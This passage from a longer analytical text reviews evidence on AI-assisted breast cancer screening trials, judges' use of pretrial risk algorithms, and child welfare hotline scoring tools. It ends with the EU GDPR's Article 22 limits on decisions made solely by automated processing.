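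The safety net warned radiologists about 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

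The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose, examination by examination, whether to use the AI. Some used it to get through the "normal" pile quickly, then switched to their usual software for the harder images. Eisemann and colleagues therefore reweighted the data so that the two groups matched in their AI tags and their pairs of readers. This changed the recall result considerably. Before the adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4 without it. Several checks supported the adjusted figures, but a study without random assignment can't rule out other differences between the groups.

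The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less watchful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Among the tagged examinations, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomized, so the difference is weak evidence at most.

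Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower. But the calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. If the tag led them to overlook others, the calculation understates the number of cancers in the tagged examinations.

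### One reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial used an AI score to set how many radiologists read each examination. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a commercial AI called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7% of the total. The rule routes each case to one radiologist or two, so a person still decides every case.

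The trial randomly assigned women to this procedure or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026, including those on *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew quickly afterwards. The table combines results from the two papers with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

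| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether screening with 44% fewer readings would leave more interval cancers. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether the data rule out the new method being worse by more than a set limit, here a 20% increase in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the margin of error ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The AI therefore passed narrowly, and the trial doesn't establish that interval cancers fell. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval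 Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

Sensitivity rose by more than chance would easily explain. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers with the AI and 262 of 355 without it, counting interval cancers as misses.

Routing alone probably didn't cause the increase. If radiologists had read exactly as before, taking away the second reader from 93% of images would at best have left detection about the same, and it would have lost any cancers that only the second reader noticed. But the radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's scores. For examinations that scored 8 or more, they could turn on marks around suspicious areas once they had finished their own reading. They also had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. (They still recalled only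 39% of these women.)

Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make readers more cautious about recalls in low-risk cases and more alert in high-risk ones. The trial therefore tested routing and advice together. To separate their effects, a trial would need another group in which two radiologists read every image with the same scores and marks.

The radiologists may also have improved with practice. Detection was 20% higher with the AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest the increase could reflect growing experience and trust.

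### The AI as second reader

When an AI replaces the second radiologist, a woman is cleared in the first round only if the first reader and the AI both clear her. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration.

The Stockholm study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared several ways of using this vote. Two radiologists and an AI independently assessed every mammogram. If any of them flagged it, a panel of two radiologists reviewed the image along with the AI's findings. Dembrower and colleagues could then count the cases each combination of first readers would have sent to the panel and see the outcomes of those cases.

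| First readers | Cases for the panel | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Reading by one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers and led to 4% fewer recalls than reading by two radiologists. It sent 868 more cases to the panel but saved about 55,600 first readings, so the total work would fall sharply even if a panel discussion took five times as long as a reading.

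The "AI alone" row actually describes joint approval, since a woman is recalled only if the AI flags her exam and the panel then agrees. Compared with two radiologists, this design would have recalled 47% fewer women and found four fewer cancers, and radiologists would have done no first readings.

A hospital that adopted it might not get those results. Radiologists had also flagged 227 of the 246 cancers in that row, and the panel knew it. In actual use, the panel would know only that the AI had flagged a case, and an AI flag alone seems to have counted for less. Subtracting the first row from the last gives the cases that only the AI flagged. The panel recalled 87 of these 1,898 women, or 5%, compared with 40% of those whom a radiologist had flagged. Of the 87, 22% had cancer, compared with 15% of the other women the panel recalled. The lower recall rate could mean that the AI's extra flags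 were weaker, but the higher cancer rate suggests that the panel demanded stronger evidence when only the AI had flagged a case, though the 22% represents only 19 cancers.

Dembrower and colleagues think the panel hesitated because it knew two colleagues had found nothing. Their later analysis, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, also concludes that panels may recall too few of the women the AI flags.

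### What arbitration throws away

Britain's AIMS research examined this problem with longer follow-up. Warren and colleagues collected past mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres and analysed 45,602 of them. They compared the original two readers with a pair made up of the first reader and a Google AI. Working in pairs, 22 radiologists and other qualified readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases as they would in a clinic, but their decisions didn't affect the women's care. The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer in the following 39 months, so they could check whether the AI had detected cancers that doctors found only later.

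| When doctors found the cancer | Two people: flagged / recalled after arbitration | Person and AI: flagged / recalled after arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At this screening | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 92.3% |
| Before the next screening | 15.4% / 5.9% | 32.4% / 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% / 5.5% | 34.0% / 8.1% |

The person and the AI together flagged about a third of the cancers that would otherwise be found later, more than twice as many as two people did. Arbitration dismissed most of these flags. After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally, with 7.8 cancers detected per 1,000 women by the person and the AI and 7.6 by two people. The AI arrangement met the study's non-inferiority limits for both sensitivity and specificity.

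The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. The researchers knew the cancer's location for 84 of them. In 36 of these cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, which gave a careful reader good reason to reject its correct warning. In 24 others, it had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators, unlike the AI, could compare the images with a woman's earlier mammograms, which may have made some of the AI's warnings look unfounded.

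The arbitrators also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 mistaken recall recommendations, or 74%. Tie-breakers in the datasets that Berger and colleagues studied rejected only 47% of the AI's errors. If arbitrators trusted the AI more, they would act on some of the early warnings they now reject, but they would also recall more healthy women.

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of first readings but increased arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every proposed recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, allowing for the images the AI couldn't process.

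A companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), shows why it was worth having people arbitrate. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran the AI on past mammograms of 115,973 women and estimated that using it as the second reader would increase the number of cancers flagged before arbitration by 17.7%. Warren and colleagues found that such an advantage almost disappeared after arbitration.

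### Images that nobody reads

Spain's AITIC trial gave the AI the largest role, letting it clear some women without a radiologist. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main results. Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women in Córdoba had their images assessed in two ways. In one, two radiologists read them without AI. In the other, a split design, the AI cleared every examination it scored from 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its advice.

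The AI cleared 19,917 women, or 63.6%, which cut the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198, so detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, and false alarms rose from 4.2% to 4.8%.

The trial's non-inferiority limit was a relative change of 5% for both detection and recall. The AI strategy met the limit on detection, where it was also significantly better than standard reading, but not on recall, which rose by 14.8%. Allegretto's news report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the same recall rates but wrongly describes them as non-inferior.

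Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers, including 54 that only the AI strategy found and 24 that only standard reading found. The AI had cleared 11 of those 24, so no radiologist looked at them in the AI strategy. Radiologists working with the AI missed the other 13. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares "11 cancers missed" when using the AI with 54 missed without it. The correct comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

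As in MASAI, the routing probably reduced the number of cancers found, while the AI's advice increased it. The additional detections must have come from the images that radiologists read with the AI's help, since nobody read the others. A programme could keep that help and have people read the low-risk images too. In Córdoba, this would have taken 39,834 more readings to find at most the 11 cancers that standard reading had caught. That is about 3,600 readings per cancer, compared with 316 for standard double reading as a whole. At the British price of about £25 a reading, finding each of these cancers would have cost roughly £91,000, before counting any extra false alarms.

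The AI may have wrongly cleared more than those 11 cancers, because the count leaves out any cancer that both strategies missed. According to ScreenPoint Medical, 10 of the 11 (91%) had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were hard to see.

Results also differed by type of image. About 45% of the women had *tomosynthesis*, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered picture of the breast. For them, detection and recall barely changed, although readings fell by 65.5%. Almost all of the extra detections and recalls came from ordinary mammograms. But nine of the 11 cancers in exams that the AI cleared without a radiologist seeing them were in the tomosynthesis group.

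Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* that the Córdoba programme had used AI to support double reading since March 2021, a year before the trial began. A programme whose radiologists are new to the AI might get different results.

### Thresholds that have to be reset

All of these designs depend on a threshold, which can stop working well when the images change. Kelly and colleagues found this when they ran the Google AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in London, without affecting the women's care. They had set its threshold using images from around 2016. At the two screening services involved, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

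The AI still ranked women with cancer above healthy women about as well as before, but the original threshold no longer worked. Differences in X-ray equipment may be part of the reason. In the older images, the AI recommended recalling 6.3% of women whose mammograms came from one model of machine and 10.9% of those whose mammograms came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. In a live programme, the original threshold would have overwhelmed the arbitrators with false alarms.

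A threshold that is too high does more damage when the AI can clear women alone, because no visible queue forms to reveal the mistake. Two services may also need months to notice a problem with detection. The silent test covered 73 cancers in total, and the results of both the AI and the radiologists varied considerably from week to week.

### Five studies side by side

Each row compares an AI arrangement with standard double reading in the same programme.

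| Study | What the AI does | Study design | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled | Readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRAIM | Tags normal images, warns of possible misses | Observational | 6.7 v 5.7 | 3.7% v 3.8% | No planned change |
| MASAI | Chooses one reader or two, marks suspicious areas | Randomised | 6.4 v 5.0 | 2.1% v 1.9% | −44% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces the second reader | Paired | 4.7 v 4.5 | 2.8% v 2.9% | −50% |
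| AIMS | Replaces the second reader | Retrospective, with new arbitration | 7.8 v 7.6 | 3.9% v 4.2% | −50% |
| AITIC | Clears low-risk images, marks suspicious areas in the rest | Paired | 7.3 v 6.3 | 5.5% v 4.8% | −64% |

Only MASAI assigned women at random, so its two groups should differ only by chance, apart from how radiologists read their images. It is the best evidence that AI can take over part of the second reader's work without a large rise in interval cancers.

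The two paired studies applied both methods to the same women, which allows precise comparisons with fewer participants. But a woman flagged by either method goes on to further checks, so researchers can't tell which interval cancers would have occurred after screening by each method alone, and a paired study can't repeat MASAI's main test. AIMS had long follow-up, but its arbitrators knew they were in a study and that no patient would be affected. PRAIM is the largest study and the closest to everyday practice, but it depends most on statistical adjustment.

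Detection rose by 15% to 29% in the three studies where first readers had the AI's help, but by only 3% to 4% in the two where the AI voted separately. This fits the idea that the extra detections come from the AI's help rather than from how cases are routed. The results also favor advice more than most of the experiments described earlier, including the one on chest X-rays, but those experiments often compared advised people with the AI alone, while these studies compared them with two unaided radiologists. The five studies also used several AI products in different countries, so the pattern is only suggestive.

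### Why extra detection need not save lives

A screening programme saves a life only if it finds a cancer that would have killed the woman, and finds it early enough for treatment to work better. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding these is *overdiagnosis*, and it exposes women to surgery and other treatment for no benefit. Screening finds other cancers a year or two sooner, but treatment would have worked just as well later.

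In the MASAI trial, screening found 76 more cancers with the AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers, so the extra 65 must be some mixture of cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, overdiagnosis and chance. If most were cancers found early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round.

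In PRAIM, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ had the largest relative increase, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. These are abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. Detection of invasive cancers, which have started to grow into surrounding tissue, rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. More than half of PRAIM's extra detections may therefore have been ductal carcinoma in situ, the type that raises the most concern about overdiagnosis.

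MASAI's figures are more encouraging. Of its 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers was the same in both groups. Radiologists found 16 cancers of the aggressive "triple-negative" type with the AI and six without it. But the largest increase among invasive cancers, from 67 to 100, was in grade I, the least aggressive. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the overall pattern as a sign of real benefit more than of overdiagnosis, but notes that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

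Interval cancers are a better guide to lives saved than detection rates, because they include many fast-growing tumours and overdiagnosis doesn't reduce them. With the AI, 38 interval cancers were larger than two centimetres or had grown into nearby tissue, compared with 48 without it. But these numbers are small, and none of the five studies measured deaths from breast cancer.

### Where programmes use it

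Sweden has gone furthest in adopting AI for screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that many Swedish regions and parts of other European countries have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. In Stockholm, the Karolinska Institute replaced one of the two radiologists with the AI from ScreenTrustCAD in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*. The new arrangement flagged more examinations than the old one but led to fewer recalls, as in the ScreenTrustCAD study. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same years.

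Britain is still testing AI in breast screening. Kelly and colleagues note that the national programme requires two human readers and that, at the time of their study, its computer system could not record an AI's verdict automatically. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes the next step, a study of several AI tools at 30 sites.

ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its European certificate nor its American clearance covers AI-only clearing with Transpara, the use that AITIC tested. In remarks that AJMC published, Gommers said that MASAI does not support replacing health professionals, because its procedure still needs at least one radiologist to read each woman's mammogram.

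## Bail and child welfare: people who can overrule a score

Courts and child welfare agencies often never learn about their mistakes, whereas a breast screening programme eventually learns about many of its own because missed cancers keep growing. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can see whether he would have skipped court or committed a crime if released. If an agency does not investigate a report of neglect, it may never find out whether the child needed help. These are *selectively observed outcomes*, because the decision determines whether anyone sees them.

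Courts and agencies that use risk scores mostly follow an advice design, in which a person sees the score and may overrule it. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, the defendant's later conduct shows whether the judge was right, but detaining a defendant against its advice leaves no such conduct to check. Data on released defendants doesn't show how detained ones would have behaved, because judges released the people who seemed safe.

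### What a randomised trial can show

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, got around this by choosing at random the hearings at which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge could demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature. Bail is needless if the defendant would have behaved without it, so

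needless bail = (defendants who would behave on a signature) − (defendants who got a signature release and behaved).

Nobody knows the first number, but random assignment makes it about the same share of cases with and without the recommendation, so it cancels out when we compare the two groups. The trial can therefore show whether the algorithm made needless demands for bail more or less common, though not how often the judge made them.

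In 1,891 hearings, the recommendation did not improve the judge's decisions. The judge's decision differed from it in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had. The algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge, especially by recommending bail for people who would have behaved. However, it recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed bail in 25% when working without it, so a less strict threshold might have narrowed the gap in errors.

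### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that differences in strictness would not affect the comparison. They studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm used facts such as age, criminal history and current charges to score each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants.

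Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released. These figures count defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they did not pay bail. The algorithm would have released far more defendants than it would have detained, so nearly six in ten of the people who stayed in jail were there against its advice. If detention had required the judge and the algorithm to agree, and judges had made the same decisions, about 7% of defendants would have stayed in jail instead of 17%.

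For each judge, Angelova and colleagues calculated

effect of discretion = (misconduct rate among defendants she released) − (misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released at her release rate).

Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. The misconduct rate under the algorithm's decisions is hard to know because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained. To estimate it, the team used the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. The judges saw similar defendants, but their release rates ranged from about 70% to 95%. The method is *quasi-experimental* because it uses this variation, which resembles an experiment but wasn't designed as one.

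The team took all defendants with scores below a cutoff and plotted each judge's misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested) against the share of the group she released. They then extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone in the group. For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, 84.5% of the total, this gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who releases 84.5% of her defendants therefore beats the algorithm if her misconduct rate is below 13.8%. The team repeated this for other cutoffs to get a benchmark for every judge.

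Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. The results were similar when the team counted only violent crimes or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

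The estimates also suggest that detention prevented little misconduct. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, or about 13 people, committed misconduct. If judges had released all 100, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. Detaining 17 people thus prevented only about 1.5 cases, so about 9% of them would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 16% of those who were released. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot. Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate but slightly raise the number of incidents, so it is better only if the freedom of about 11 people outweighs one more missed court date or arrest.

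### Discretion for judges with a good record

A court could use these results to build an unusual split design, in which the routing rule depends on the judge's record instead of the case. Judges who have beaten the algorithm would keep their discretion, and the algorithm would decide the other judges' cases.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger group, whose misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and a weaker group, whose rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's. The average across both groups was 2.4 points above, so the stronger group must account for about 22% of the total. If only those judges had discretion, the overall misconduct rate would be about 0.3 points below the algorithm's (0.22 × 1.5).

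| Who may overrule the algorithm | Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm alone |
| --- | --- |
| All judges | 2.4 points higher |
| No judges | Same |
| Only the stronger group | 0.3 points lower |

Almost all of the improvement comes from taking discretion away from the weaker judges. Leaving it with the stronger ones adds little, perhaps less than the gain in the table, because a good record is partly luck. When the team compared each judge's earlier and later cases, about 69% of the predicted differences between judges persisted. If the stronger group kept 69% of its lead over the average judge, it would beat the algorithm by only 0.3 points in later cases, and the scheme would beat full automation by less than 0.1 points.

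Finding the stronger judges is also difficult. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases and released about 510 defendants. A misconduct rate based on 510 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone, which is larger than the stronger group's whole advantage. A judge would need about 2,900 cases, or 16 years' work at the average pace, to cut the error to 0.75 points. Angelova and colleagues say that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

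Once a judge loses her discretion, she no longer makes the decisions that could show she should get it back. If most judges follow the algorithm, the court also loses the differences between judges that made it possible to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. A court that adopted this design would need to let some randomly chosen judges keep deciding freely to find out whether the algorithm still worked.

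Two defendants with the same record would still face different rules depending on who was on duty. But luck would matter less than it does now, when one judge releases 70% of defendants and another 95%, because most cases would fall under one cutoff. Accuracy also did not come at the expense of racial equality in this city, where judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants of equal estimated risk.

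Legitimacy is harder to secure, because a defendant can ask a judge to consider his circumstances, while a fixed score leaves him nobody to persuade. In practice, he has little chance of persuading a judge now, because hearings in this city typically last less than five minutes and judges generally decide beforehand. An agency could also limit discretion without dividing its staff into two classes. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Flowler, 2026) describes how agencies ration overrides because too many threaten consistency. If every judge were allowed only a few overrides, each would have a reason to save them for cases where she knew something important.

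The most serious objection is that the algorithm learned from records of past arrests and missed court dates, and the study tested it on the same kinds of records. If police arrest some people more readily than others for the same behaviour, the algorithm learns that pattern and scores better on the test as a result. A judge who rightly discounts such scores could look unskilled. The study shows that most judges were worse than the algorithm at predicting what the court would later record, which is the task the law sets them, but it can't show whether those records are fair.

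A judge's record may reflect fear of blame as well as skill at prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases, apparently because judges get less blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. Scrutiny can also push judges toward detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges up for re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

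### A hotline tool that showed the wrong scores

Evidence from child welfare is more favourable to human discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which summarises hundreds of items from public records in a score from 1 to 20. In the original version, one model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, a flag appeared, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

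The county later discovered that some of the tool's searches for a family's history wrongly returned zeros, so the tool often displayed the wrong score. This fault allowed a rare test of whether staff follow bad advice, because showing them wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

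In a follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that the displayed score was right in 22% of 10,946 cases, too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though most errors were small. The flag was missing from 69% of the cases that should have had one.

Staff paid attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 77% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. But they investigated the high-risk cases just as often when the flag was missing. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated more often than in cases where the same correct score was displayed accurately. These extra investigations seem justified, because the county more often went on to offer the family services or reopen an old case.

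Staff could overrule a wrong score without knowing that the tool was broken, because they had heard the call and could open the records that the tool had failed to read. A worker who saw a low score could still find a long list of earlier reports in the family's file. Many workers had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that showing staff the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

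One warning sign was that when the tool wrongly flagged a case, staff seemed to investigate more often than the risk justified. There were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that staff find it easier to ignore a misleading score than a rule that makes them ask permission.

The fault did not affect cases at random, which weakens the whole comparison. Zeros distort scores most for families with long histories, so the cases with low displayed scores may have been riskier than their correct scores indicated. The check on whether investigations were justified is also limited because it covers only families that staff chose to investigate.

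Fogliato and colleagues also estimated which cases the tool would have selected by itself if it had investigated the same share of families:

| Share of cases investigated | Black child involved / other cases | Poorer neighbourhood / other cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 68% / 59% | 66% / 61% |
| Staff with the tool | 62% / 53% | 58% / 57% |
| Tool alone | 66% / 51% | 65% / 54% |

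Staff using the tool produced smaller gaps by race and by poverty than the tool alone would have. They did this by using other information, which happened to point to a more even mix of families, rather than by overruling the score more often for one group. Introducing the tool had no clear effect on either gap after adjustment for the type of case. The racial comparison uses the scores staff saw, which contained faults, so a working tool might have produced a different gap. A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because nobody observed how many children in each group needed help.

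### A trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. To check on children whom nobody investigated, they linked the trial's 4,681 children to statewide hospital records, which include injuries and other warning signs whether or not the agency visited the family.

Teams of about five workers read out the allegation, looked up the family's history and agreed on whether to investigate. For a random half of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child within two years. The tool that produced the score had no access to the current allegation.

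Hospital admissions with injuries fell by 21% when teams could see the score, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child. That drop is just short of statistical significance, though the improvement in a combined index of six warning signs just reaches it. The number of investigations stayed the same, and teams investigated children with high and low scores at similar rates with and without the tool, but they chose better among them when they could see the score. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

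For legal and practical reasons, the trial had no group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated limits on how well it could have done, and concluded that teams with the tool would probably have done better than the tool alone. Access to the score seemed to reduce investigations of low-risk Black children, whom teams without it had investigated far more often than other low-risk children. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so that finding needs repeating elsewhere.

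### Why bail and child welfare point different ways

Part of the contrast arises because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues tested whether overrides improved on the algorithm. The hotline studies tested whether staff overrode a larger share of wrong scores than of right ones, which is a much easier standard to meet. Suppose 10 of every 100 scores would lead to the wrong decision, and a worker overrules 40% of those and 30% of the others. She meets the hotline studies' standard, but she corrects only 4 decisions and makes 27 right ones wrong. The Colorado trial is better evidence that discretion can help, because it measured harm to children.

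Hotline workers and bail judges also had different information. A hotline worker hears the allegation, which may be decisive and isn't among the tool's inputs. Colorado law, for example, requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. Bail judges mostly worked from a short report that contained the algorithm's inputs and a few extra details, and those details often misled them. The weaker judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much.

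The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After another defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Extra information helped the few judges who knew which parts of it mattered. In a survey of 28 judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race.

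In bail, the algorithm also predicts what the law tells judges to prevent, but a child welfare tool does not. Allegheny County's human services department says its tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Removal is another official decision, and a high chance of it doesn't show that a visit now would help. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had been the subject of an investigation within the past year. A worker can therefore be right to overrule a score even when they agree with its prediction.

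Feedback may matter too, though none of these studies tested it. A bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, and if a defendant she released is arrested again, a different judge usually handles the case. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on released defendants who committed misconduct. Child welfare staff see more of the consequences of past decisions because the same families are reported again. Children in the Colorado trial averaged 2.2 reports each within 17 months.

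Training alone is a less convincing explanation. The bail judges had learned how the scoring system worked, and most still did worse than the system. The Colorado teams had practised on examples where the score alone would give the wrong answer, and many of the Allegheny workers had years of experience reading the raw records. People may benefit more from knowing what a score leaves out than from knowing how it works.

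An override is more likely to be right when the tool is broken. The hotline results are a good reason to keep people who can read the original records in case the tool is faulty. They don't show that the same people would improve on a tool that was working properly.

### What became of the tools

The city in the bail study temporarily stopped using its algorithm in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the interviews that supplied some of its data. Allegheny County kept its tool. Allegheny County DHS (2019) reports that a second version replaced the first in December 2018, and the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as supporting hotline staff without replacing their judgment. The Colorado county made its tool available for all reported children when the trial ended in 2022. Oregon dropped its tool that year. Grimon and Mills cite Oregon's decision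 when they describe how worries about bias have held back adoption.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Both supporters and critics of the scores expected larger effects. The finding is not surprising if other judges resemble those in the bail study, who rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain.

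## Laws that say when a person must decide

The judges and hotline workers in these studies could overrule a score because their courts and agencies had adopted an advice design. An organisation can't always choose its design, because the law may require a person to make certain decisions. These statutes rarely mention splits or joint approval, but each permits some designs and rules out others.

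### Europe's limit on AI-only decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

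A split design needs one of these exceptions for every significant decision that the AI makes alone. An advice design avoids this requirement only if the person really decides. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, she must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and token involvement doesn't count.

Requiring an AI and a person to agree can produce either a human decision or an automated one, depending on what happens when they disagree. Of the two benefits offices described earlier, the first punishes people only if the AI and a caseworker both find fraud, so the AI's verdict alone can't lead to a punishment. The second clears people only if both find nothing wrong, so the AI's verdict is enough for a punishment even when the caseworker objects. That looks very much like an automated decision, although a caseworker has read every file.

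In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to scores that somebody else acts on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, Article 22 wouldn't cover the agency, and the lender wouldn't know how the score was produced. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

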